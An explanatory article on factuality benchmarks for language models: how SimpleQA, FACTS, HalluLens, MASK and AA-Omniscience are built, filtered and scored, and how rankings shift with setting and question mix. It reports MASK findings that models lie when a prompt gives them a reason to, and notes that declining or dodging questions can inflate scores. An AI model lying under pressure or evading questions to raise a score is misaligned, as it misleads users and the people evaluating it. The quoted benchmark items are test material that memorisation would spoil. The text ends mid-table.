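# Factuality benchmarks for language models, and whether factual accuracy costs helpfulness or general skill

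## What a factuality benchmark measures

A factuality benchmark is a set of questions or writing tasks that tests a language model's factuality, meaning how far its statements agree with established facts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently even when they lack the relevant facts, so a wrong date reads as smoothly as a right one. Developers publish factuality scores when they release new models, and researchers use the same tests to check whether a change in training has made a model more reliable.

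A typical question is "Who played harmonica on the theme song of the American television series *The Rockford Files*?" Suppose one model replies "Tommy Morgan", another "Charlie McCoy", and a third "I don't know". The benchmark includes a reference answer, written in advance, which here is "Tommy Morgan". A grader, sometimes a person but now usually another language model, compares each response with the reference answer and labels the three correct, incorrect and not attempted, respectively. Declining to answer is called abstention or, in some papers, hedging.

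The harmonica question comes from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite built at Google. Its labels follow those of SimpleQA, an earlier set of short fact questions, and it adds one for cases where the grader cannot tell whether the response matches the reference answer. Its main measure is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Neither the wrong answer "Charlie McCoy" nor "I don't know" gets credit on that measure, although a user who acts on the answers would much rather have the second.

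### Memory, documents and search

In the FACTS suite, a model has to answer the harmonica question from memory, without a search engine or documents. Researchers call this closed-book testing, and it measures parametric knowledge, meaning what the model can recall from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In real use, models often have other sources, as when a lawyer pastes in a contract and asks about termination, or a chatbot searches the web before it replies. A model working from memory may fail because it never stored the fact. With a document, it may misread the text or add something the text doesn't contain, and with a search engine, it may search for the wrong thing or stop too early.

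The suite has a separate part for each setting, plus one for images:

- **Parametric** has 2,104 short closed-book questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia. Nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia, so a miss more likely reflects a failure to store or retrieve the fact than a gap in the training data.
- **Grounding** supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), tells the model to use nothing else, and asks for a long response such as a summary. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports all of it and it also deals with the request.
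- **Search** has 1,884 questions, many of which take several lookups. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model must first identify. Every model uses the same search engine, so differences in score come from the models.
- **Multimodal** has about 1,500 questions on pictures, such as the genus of a butterfly in a photograph. It mixes reading the image with recall.

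The overall FACTS score is the plain average of the four accuracies. These are the figures, in per cent, for five of the fifteen models that Cheng and colleagues tested:

| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
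| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |

Of fifteen models, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first at grounding, which means keeping its answers within a supplied document, and thirteenth at answering with search. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 20 points higher on search but 5 points lower on grounding, a drop larger than the margins of error. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the announcement of the suite, reports that the newer model made 55% fewer errors on search and 35% fewer on closed-book questions. Those two figures alone would give the false impression that Gemini had become more factual on every kind of task. OpenAI's o3 also ranks very differently depending on the task, placing fourth when it answers from memory and fourteenth when it works from a document.

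The Google team's choice of search questions may have pushed 2.5 Pro down the ranking, which is a reason to discount part of the search result. The team removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model of the same generation, could answer without searching. For two of the four batches of questions, it also selected against those that a Gemini model could answer with search. This cannot explain the grounding result, because the team did not filter the grounding questions this way.

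Newer models still rank differently depending on the setting. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, listed GPT-5.2 first on grounding in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both search and closed-book recall, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro still first on images. Calling one model "more factual" than another therefore means little without naming the setting.

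### Hallucination and honesty

People often call any false statement by a language model a "hallucination". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argues for a narrower use. It defines factuality by whether a response is consistent with the world, and hallucination by whether it is consistent with what the model had access to, namely its training data and the text the user supplied. A response that conflicts with the user's text, or that the text doesn't support, is an intrinsic hallucination. One that is inconsistent with the training data, and that the user's text can neither support nor refute, is an extrinsic hallucination.

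At the end of 2024, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 may say that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it matches the training data, so on this definition it is not a hallucination. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a document claims that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and a model is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the text. In their review of FaithEval, a benchmark that includes deliberately false documents, Bang and colleagues report that models often make this kind of mistake, falling back on common knowledge instead of following the document.

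The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Abstaining prevents a hallucination but adds no knowledge, whereas access to a search engine would have corrected the Tokyo answer. The distinction is harder to apply when measuring models, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contain. HalluLens relies on the assumption that the data include Wikipedia, and its questions are generated from Wikipedia pages. FACTS Parametric relies on much the same assumption, so on short questions a test of extrinsic hallucination and a closed-book test of factuality look very similar. The difference is clearer on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Bang and colleagues class it as a factuality benchmark because a model's answer that repeats a misconception is often consistent with its training data.

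A test of honesty compares what a model states with what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so the researchers use as a stand-in the answer a model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided the answer is stable. They ask the model a neutral question three times, add two related questions for yes-or-no matters, and record that the model has no belief if the replies conflict. They then raise the same matter in a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as an instruction to write publicity for a client. A grader model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares them.

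Accuracy is different from honesty. The American poverty rate was 11.4% in 2020. A model that gives this figure in reply to a plain question but writes "below 5%" in a campaign leaflet is lying. A model that believes a wrong figure and gives it in both places is inaccurate but honest. Hallucination also differs from lying. HalluLens includes questions about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. A model that describes the shop's novels has hallucinated, but it has lied in MASK's sense only if it holds a stable belief that the shop does not exist.

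Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). This is good evidence that a knowledge test cannot replace an honesty test, but weaker evidence that scale itself lowers honesty. Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty largely to design decisions and fine-tuning, and later results fit that explanation. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95 for honesty, compared with 72 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025.

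The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so dodging the issue raises it just as telling the truth does. The score also counts cases where the model had no stable belief. Scale AI puts these two kinds of case at roughly 25 to 35% of responses, depending on the model.

### What a higher score may cost

Factuality tests have a similar loophole, since a model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. On the short-question part of HalluLens, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, declined 57% of the questions and got 27% of the rest wrong. GPT-4o declined 4% and got 45% of the rest wrong. Llama looks more factual when only attempted questions are counted, but GPT-4o answered more of the full set correctly, 53% to Llama's 32%.

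The better model depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking, and reluctance to answer can be useful. When Bang and colleagues asked models about animals, medicines, shops and events that do not exist, Llama 3.1 405B treated them as real in 7% of cases and GPT-4o in 42%.

A model can also say less without declining to answer, by leaving out anything that might be wrong, and this is harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons in a financial report for a fall in revenue and is told, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This response contains nothing false, but it is useless to the user. Helpfulness is how well a response serves the user's request. Researchers usually measure it by having people or a grader model choose the better of two responses, or by scoring each response against a rubric,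 a list of what a good response should contain.

A model could also become more factual and stay just as helpful on factual questions, but lose general skill, which means performance on tasks other than factual recall, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. This worry is reasonable because a model uses the same weights for factual recall and these other tasks, so training that changes the weights to improve factual accuracy may make the model worse at the others.

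A gain in factuality therefore doesn't show whether the model answers less or less usefully, or whether it has lost other abilities. The relevant comparison is between a model after factuality training and the same model before it (the starting model). Comparing Llama with GPT-4o cannot answer either question, because the two differ in size, training data and much else.

### Three ways to train for factuality

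Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Factuality training usually comes later and uses one or more of three methods.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, developers collect prompts with the responses they want and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. For factuality, the responses might be correct answers, or "I don't know" where the model lacks the fact. If the examples contain facts that are new to the model, it may learn to make confident claims that its knowledge doesn't support. Bang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on new facts encouraged hallucination.

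**Preference optimisation** works from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. In its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), training minimises the following quantity for each pair:

−log σ( β [ log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ) − log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, b the better response and w the worse one. π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to a response, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as b becomes more probable relative to w than it was under the starting model. β controls how close training keeps the model to its starting point. In factuality work, the better response is typically the one with fewer false claims. If it also tends to be shorter, the model can learn to be brief as well as accurate.

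Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses instead of on example answers. A reward function scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward that only subtracts points for false claims is highest when the model makes no claims, and a reward that only adds points for correct answers never discourages guessing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict people's preferences. Bang and colleagues note that this method can make a model lose abilities it had already acquired, which researchers call the alignment tax.

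## How short-answer fact datasets are written, checked and filtered

Researchers usually judge factuality training by the change in a model's score on short questions, and the change is often only a few points. A difference that small can come from the questions themselves if some reference answers are wrong, dozens of questions cover nearly the same fact, or the dataset's builders picked questions that are unusually hard for one family of models.

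### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

By 2024, older question sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. OpenAI responded with SimpleQA, a harder set of 4,326 questions written by human annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how the set was built.

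Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so a trainer had to ask "which city" or "which company". The answer also had to stay the same over time. Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* may change with the next season, so a question about him had to name a season, and trainers weren't allowed to add "as of 2023" instead. Trainers had to link to a web page that supported the answer. The information also had to be available by 31 December 2023, so that the set would be fair to models whose training data stopped around then.

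SimpleQA questions also had to be hard. While writing a question, the trainer looked at four responses to it from OpenAI models and labelled each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the trainer had to replace the question. For most of the project, the responses all came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one version with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let some easier questions through and made the set more informative about small models.

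Researchers call this adversarial filtering, which means keeping only questions that chosen models get wrong. OpenAI's version is mild, since three of the four responses could be right. At least one had to be a false answer, so a question that all four models declined to answer would not have qualified.

ChatGPT then flagged questions with faults such as a missing unit or a second possible answer, and the trainers revised them. After that, a second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer and judged whether it had one indisputable answer that would not change over time. The team dropped the question if the two answers differed or the second trainer had doubts.

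The first trainer had given one link and the second gave between one and three. The team also kept a question only if these links led to at least two different web domains. This protects against a mistake on a single website, but websites copy from one another, so two domains can repeat the same mistake. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

To estimate how many faults remained, the team gave 1,000 randomly chosen questions to a third trainer. The grader model marked 56 of the trainer's answers as wrong, and the researchers read all 56. The grader was wrong in 15 cases. In seven, the trainer had answered only part of the question, for example by giving a year when the question asked for a month and year. In six, the trainer had contradicted the source they cited. The other 28 cases, 2.8% of the sample, revealed real problems with the data, and Wei and colleagues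 estimated SimpleQA's error rate at around 3%.

One of the faulty questions is about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition, a fair in Vancouver. The car appeared in both 2014 and 2015, so a model can give a true answer and still be marked wrong. Another is about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, for which history.com and Wikipedia give different dates.

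The 3% estimate is probably too low. The check could find a fault only where the third trainer disagreed with the reference answer, so it missed any error that all three trainers took from the same mistaken page. Wei and colleagues also assume that the grader never accepted a wrong answer from the third trainer. An underestimate mattered little in 2024, when the best model they tested answered 43% of the questions correctly, but it matters more as models approach scores at which most of the answers marked wrong could be due to faults in the answer key.

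### Repairing SimpleQA

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) rechecked the SimpleQA questions for *SimpleQA Verified* and kept fewer than a quarter of them. They also recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score after each filtering step. F1 combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions the model attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro declines only about 1% of the questions, so its F1 is almost the same as its accuracy on all questions.

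| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' limits on crawling | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
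| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Select for difficulty | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Much of the shrinkage came from removing repetitive questions. SimpleQA contained 119 questions (2.7% of the set) about when Colombian municipalities were founded, including Motavita (1816) and Turbo (1840), and smaller clusters on Indian vehicle registration codes and episodes of *South Park*. Haas and colleagues suspect that the way the project rewarded annotators led individuals to write many questions from one template, although OpenAI's release doesn't identify who wrote each question. A model that had learned one table of founding dates could gain more than the half point that separated GPT-5 from o3 on the original questions.

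The Google team looked for such clusters by turning each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the lists. They counted questions as duplicates if their similarity was above a chosen threshold. They then compared the questions' wording, giving more weight to rare words, and reviewed the matches by hand.

The publishers' step removed 809 questions because of website owners' restrictions, not the questions' quality. Website owners can use a file on their site to tell companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic not to use their pages for certain purposes, including training. SimpleQA's questions are often so obscure that only a few websites hold the answer, and the team dropped every question whose reference pages came from publishers with such controls. The next cut balanced the types of answer. A third of SimpleQA's answers were dates and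 a quarter were people's names, so a model that was particularly weak on dates would have scored much lower overall.

The team then looked for wrong and ambiguous reference answers by comparing the listed sources with the answers of several models that had access to search. It corrected some entries and removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%. OpenAI's estimate of 3% covered a different set of questions. Haas and colleagues had already repeatedly favoured hard questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, which also selects for faulty questions.

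For example, suppose that 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and that a model answers 70% of the other 970 correctly. If the builders remove every question where the model's answer matches the reference, 291 sound questions remain. Nearly all of the 30 faulty ones also remain, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong reference. Filtering alone has raised the share of faulty questions from 3% to about 9%. The share for SimpleQA as a whole is therefore probably between 3% and 12%.

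OpenAI's grader required numeric answers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with a written range for each question. Counts up to 50 still had to match exactly, while numbers from 51 to 10,000 generally had a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, so the grader now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, including one model's answer of 8,333 that had previously been marked wrong.

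The ranges can also be too wide. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the accepted range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. One model's answer gave 2,111,532 as the exact official figure, and the new rule marks it correct despite its false precision. Across the whole set, the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about two points on the same questions.

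Cleaning had made the test easier, so as a last step the researchers removed 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by nearly three points, about the drop expected if it had answered all 73 correctly.

Scores on the smaller set are less precise. For a model that gets about half of the questions right, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions is about 1.5 points with 4,326 questions and 3.1 with 1,000. The margin for the original set is somewhat too low, because its 119 questions on one narrow subject provide less information than 119 unrelated ones would. Even so, a two-point gain on SimpleQA Verified could easily be chance.

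### Starting from what users ask

SimpleQA's annotators wrote questions about whatever came to mind, including the founding dates of Colombian towns. For FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues started from questions that reflected the interests of many users. Some still read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown". Popular questions tend to be easy, so the team chose the least frequent topics among those with enough user interest.

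A language model sorted the questions by criteria close to OpenAI's. Each question had to cover one fact and have one unambiguous answer that either stays the same or applies to a stated date. The criteria also excluded yes-or-no questions, because a model can guess the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, then produced a provisional answer to each question, called a silver label to distinguish it from a gold label, which people have confirmed. The team kept a question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported the silver label.

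The next filter was much stricter than OpenAI's. Five strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered the questions from memory. The filter removed any question for which even one model's answer matched the silver label.

Three people outside the team then checked each remaining question against the web. They could reject an answer if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if the matter was disputed. They also had to confirm that a Wikipedia page supported the answer. They could propose a correction, which another annotator had to approve.

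This human check had more wrong labels to catch than OpenAI's. When Gemini's silver label was wrong and an open model answered correctly, the filter counted the open model as mistaken and kept the question, which raised the share of wrong labels among the remaining questions. The annotators were also in a worse position to notice these errors, because they saw Gemini's answer and a supporting link before they began, whereas SimpleQA's second trainer had to find the answer independently. People who see a plausible answer may look less hard for another one. Having three annotators helps, and Cheng and colleagues told them not to rely on the link alone, but the paper reports no error rate comparable to OpenAI's.

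The criteria also leave some room for interpretation. One published question is "cristian mijares record", with the reference answer "59 wins, 9 losses, and 2 draws". The question has no date, so the answer stays true only as long as the boxer doesn't fight again.

### Letting a model write the questions

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, automated most of the work. Their set, from the model-benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on fields such as law, health and software engineering. An agent, a program built around OpenAI's GPT-5, writes the questions from authoritative sources, such as a software project's documentation, and uses the most recent version where one is available. The source text contains the answer, so the agent doesn't have to rely on GPT-5's memory.

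Questions drawn from a text can make sense only to someone who has that text open, and much of the agent's revision fixes this problem. One draft, "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?", referred to an example on a particular page. The agent changed it to ask which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop, which a programmer can answer without the page. A legal draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases did, so the agent changed the question to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020.

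The agent removes questions that it can't repair. One asked how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce each year at a price of 70 cents per pound, which has no single answer without further assumptions. Another asked for the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, which has a clear answer but is a fact about a web page rather than about Python.

The agent also removes near-duplicates and tests the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set is hard enough. People review and validate the output, but Jackson and colleagues publish no estimate of how many reference answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis has since corrected some ambiguous or mistaken questions.

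Automation makes it easy to add subjects and replace old questions, which is slow and expensive with human annotators. But GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised every question, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit other models in the GPT-5 family. If the difficulty filter also removed more of what GPT-5 knows, it would have the opposite effect, and the published results don't separate the two.

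### What filtering does to the scores

Adversarial filtering keeps a test useful for longer. If every leading model answers 97% of the questions correctly, the differences between their scores are smaller than the answer key's error rate. But a filter built from certain models removes questions those models answer correctly, and it may keep questions that other models answer correctly. This would put the models used for filtering, and any others with similar training data, at a disadvantage.

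The best evidence on this comes from Haas and colleagues, who ran thirteen models on both the original SimpleQA and their own version, using the same grader. These are the F1 scores for eight of the models. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Closest model in the filter | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o itself | 38.4 | 34.9 | −3.5* |
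| Claude Opus 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.3 | 28.3 | −4.0* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.1 | 18.7 | −4.4* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.6 | 28.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.1 | 55.6 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | none | 31.9 | 33.3 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 50.5 | 52.3 | +1.8 |
| o4-mini | GPT-4o | 20.5 | 23.4 | +2.9* |

The three models whose scores dropped significantly are one used in the filter and two close successors of another. This is what one would expect if filtering lowers the scores of related models. The drops are large enough to change a ranking, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than o4-mini on the original questions but nearly five points lower on the filtered ones.

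The evidence isn't conclusive. GPT-5 and o4-mini come from the same company as GPT-4o, but their scores rose, so having the same developer isn't enough to lower a model's score. The Google team also changed the mix of topics, the answer types and the reference answers between the two tests, and any of these changes could have moved a model's score by a few points. Separating the causes would require a control set of 1,000 questions that were cleaned in the same way but not selected for difficulty.

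Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on Google's SimpleQA Verified, but its margin over GPT-5 is smaller there (3.3 points) than on OpenAI's original questions (4.6 points), so the filter does not appear to favour Google's own models.

OpenAI filtered SimpleQA's questions for difficulty using only its own models, so Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models to see whether the questions were hard for other models too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. The questions are therefore not difficult only for GPT models, but the filter could still be moderately biased against them. Claude declined 35% of the questions and got 44.5% of the rest right, compared with 38% for GPT-4o on the questions it attempted. That gap could come from a filter that works against GPT models, or from Claude's tendency to answer only when its confidence is fairly high.

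Cheng and colleagues used open-weight models in their filter so that none of the proprietary models on their leaderboard would affect which questions were chosen. This is fairer to the proprietary models than the filter in SimpleQA Verified. But it makes the test unsuitable for the five open models used in the filter, which would score close to zero by design, except on questions where the annotators later changed the answer or where a model answers differently on a second try. Close relatives of those five may also get scores that understate their knowledge.

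Filtering also changes what a score means. Suppose an older model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 ordinary questions, and a benchmark builder keeps only the other 100. A newer model that correctly answers the same 900 and half of the remaining 100 would score 50% on the benchmark but 95% on the original questions. Reporting that this model gets half of its facts wrong would overstate its error rate on ordinary questions by a factor of ten.

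The factor of ten is made up, and nobody can work out the real one from a filtered score alone, because it also depends on how many questions the builders discarded and how well the new model would have done on them. Obscure questions add to the gap, and Haas and colleagues describe SimpleQA as mostly niche knowledge. A low score on filtered questions therefore doesn't show whether a model's everyday answers are reliable. Measuring that would take a random sample of real questions, with the easy ones left in. Filtered sets are better suited to comparing models, provided none of them is closely related to a model used for filtering.

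### Leaked and outdated questions

If a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can repeat the answers without having learned the facts from any other source. Learning the same facts from Wikipedia is not contamination, because the test is meant to measure that knowledge. SimpleQA's questions and answers are all public, so anyone who collects web text for training may include them by accident.

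The usual protection is to keep some questions private. FACTS Parametric has 1,052 public and 1,052 private questions. Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs every official evaluation, and a model's accuracy is the average over the two halves. Artificial Analysis released only 600 of the original 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions. The margin of error for a single model on those 600 is about four points, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using them to draw conclusions about any one subject. Testing a model on its developer's servers still reveals the private questions to the developer, though not the answers.

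Splitting a dataset into public and private halves can also reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised the public answers should score higher on the public half. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page for the version released in October 2026, compares 86 models' net scores on the two halves. The net score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The correlation between public and private scores is 0.991, and public scores are on average 0.2 points lower.

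A high correlation means that the public questions rank the models almost exactly as the private ones do, but it would stay high even if leaked answers had raised every model's public score by ten points. The average difference between public and private scores rules that out. Neither figure rules out that one of the 86 models is contaminated, but that model would appear as a single point away from the line.

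The comparison also dates from the launch of the new version, when models had had little chance to train on its public questions. The company had picked the original version's public questions so that models would score about the same on them as on the full set. If it did so again, the close match partly results from that selection. The 0.991 is therefore most useful as a baseline. If newer models' scores on the public questions start to exceed their scores on the full set, leakage becomes a likely explanation.

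Test sets also become less useful as models improve. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. The company removed the 600 public questions and the saturated ones, which no longer distinguished between models because most answered them correctly. It also repaired faulty questions and added new ones. At most 3,000 of the 5,400 private questions remain, so at least 2,400 had stopped being useful within about a year.

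Removing saturated questions is a form of adversarial filtering and lowers scores in the same way. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in questions, not to any decline in the models. Someone who compared scores from early and late 2026 without checking the version might wrongly conclude that a newer model had become less factual.

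Facts can also go out of date or be too new for some models to know. SimpleQA contains nothing about events after OpenAI's cut-off at the end of 2023, so a model could score well and still know little about the past two years. AA-Omniscience emphasises recent information, which puts models with older training data at some disadvantage. Jackson and colleagues consider this reasonable because users need current facts. They expect the effect to be small, since fewer than 2% of their original questions depend on information that first became public in 2025.

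### Scores with and without search

Closed-book scores and scores with web search differ so much that they shouldn't appear in the same ranking. Haas and colleagues report that models answer SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly when they can use tools such as search, while the best model in their closed-book test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 55% of the time. If one developer reports 95% with search and another reports 55% without it, readers may be unable to tell from the 40-point gap which model knows more.

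SimpleQA scores jump when models can search the web, mostly because of how OpenAI built the dataset. Every question came with web pages from at least two domains that state the answer, so a model with a search engine often has to find only one page and copy a name or date from it. The questions and reference answers are also online, so a model with unrestricted web access might find them.

Search helps much less when the question doesn't lead straight to a page. For one part of their separate search benchmark, Cheng and colleagues replaced the main name in simple questions with a description, so that "What is the birthplace of John Lennon?" might become a question about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. The Gemini models available at the time scored 30% on these questions without search and 38% with it. Because search can add eight points on one set of questions and more than forty on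 another, no fixed correction can convert a search score into a closed-book one.

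## Which subjects the questions cover

Two closed-book tests can rank models differently even if every reference answer is right, because each score is an average over the facts the builders chose. For a test with k subjects,

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where aᵢ is the model's accuracy on subject i and wᵢ is that subject's share of the questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Model A correctly answers 70% of questions about entertainment and 30% of questions about law, while Model B manages 50% and 45%.

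| Mix of questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% entertainment, 20% law | 62% | 49% |
| 20% entertainment, 80% law | 38% | 46% |

Model A leads whenever entertainment makes up more than about 43% of the test. If one model were better at both subjects, it would lead with any mix of the two, so readers can use the scores for each subject to check whether a ranking depends on that mix.

The same arithmetic applies when comparing one model before and after training. If factuality training raised accuracy by five points on entertainment and lowered it by five on law, overall accuracy would rise by three points on the first mix and fall by three on the second.

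### The mix in SimpleQA

As far as the published method shows, OpenAI's annotators had no subject quotas when they wrote SimpleQA's questions. Wei and colleagues later used ChatGPT to sort the questions by topic. It put 858 under science and technology, 709 under politics and 550 under art, which together make up 49% of the set. Dates account for 32.8% of the answers, people for 24.1%, numbers for 15.3% and places for 9.9%, with the rest classed as "other".

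Wikipedia is by far the most common source for SimpleQA's questions. Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis about television series, games and films, is second with 410 questions. British university sites account for 154 and the film database IMDb for 121. A SimpleQA score therefore mostly reflects how well a model remembers the kind of fact found on Wikipedia.

The mix of answer types also affects a model's score. A model that improved by ten points only on date questions would gain 3.3 points on SimpleQA, where 33% of the answers are dates, but only two points on a test where 20% are.

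Haas and colleagues rebalanced the set during their repair, mainly to even out the answer types. Numbers now make up about a fifth of the answers. Their second aim was to even out the topics, as they considered science and technology overrepresented. The mix of subjects changed more than the kind of task, since only 3.7% of the final questions need reasoning, such as working out the gap between two dates, and 7.3% need more than one step.

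A more even mix isn't necessarily more realistic. People may well ask chatbots for dates more often than for places.

### Trivia, popular questions and paid work

One way to choose subjects is to take any question that is hard to answer but easy to check. SimpleQA asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Hardly anyone will ask a chatbot these questions, but each has one short answer that two people can confirm independently and that a model can't easily work out from other knowledge. Such questions test memory well if a model that remembers obscure facts in one field also tends to remember them in others. The results by subject below suggest that this is only partly true.

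FACTS Parametric starts from subjects that interest many users, including politics, sport and technology, which ties its scores more closely to what people want to know. Cheng and colleagues then filtered for rare topics and hard questions, which weakens that tie because the remaining questions resemble users' questions in subject but not in difficulty. The requirement for a single, stable answer in Wikipedia also rules out much of what people ask, such as today's opening hours or whether they qualify for a benefit. Even a representative sample of users' questions would weight them by how often they are asked rather than by the harm a wrong answer could do, so a question about a rapper's hometown might count for more than one about a drug interaction.

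Jackson and colleagues looked for economically important fields for AA-Omniscience, where people increasingly use language models and the work depends on precise facts. Their original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. They calculate that these domains accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024. HalluHard, a benchmark for long answers, similarly focuses on legal, medical, research and coding questions.

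Wrong answers at work can be expensive, which is the argument for this approach. But wages measure what employers pay for an industry's labour, and recalling facts is a small and unknown part of that labour. The 44% figure is a reason to include these fields, but it doesn't settle how many questions each should get. Some of the questions are also about professional subjects without asking for facts a professional would need to remember. An example in the grader's instructions asks which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 court case, a fact that a practising lawyer would look up. Jackson and colleagues reply that remembered knowledge still helps a model with a search engine, because the model needs to understand a field's context and acronyms to search well. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results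 may not apply to work elsewhere.

The choice of questions can make a large difference to how models compare. On AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly in late 2025, three points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4. On FACTS Parametric, it scored 33.2%, which was 23 points behind GPT-5 and 25 behind Grok 4. The gaps may differ because of the subject matter, because AA-Omniscience tells every model to admit when it doesn't know, or because the two tests used different difficulty filters. Nobody has separated these causes by giving the same models both sets of questions with the same instructions.

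### Different leaders in different fields

Within AA-Omniscience, the instructions and scoring are the same for every domain, so comparisons between fields are cleaner. These models had the highest net scores in November 2025:

| Domain | Leading model |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |
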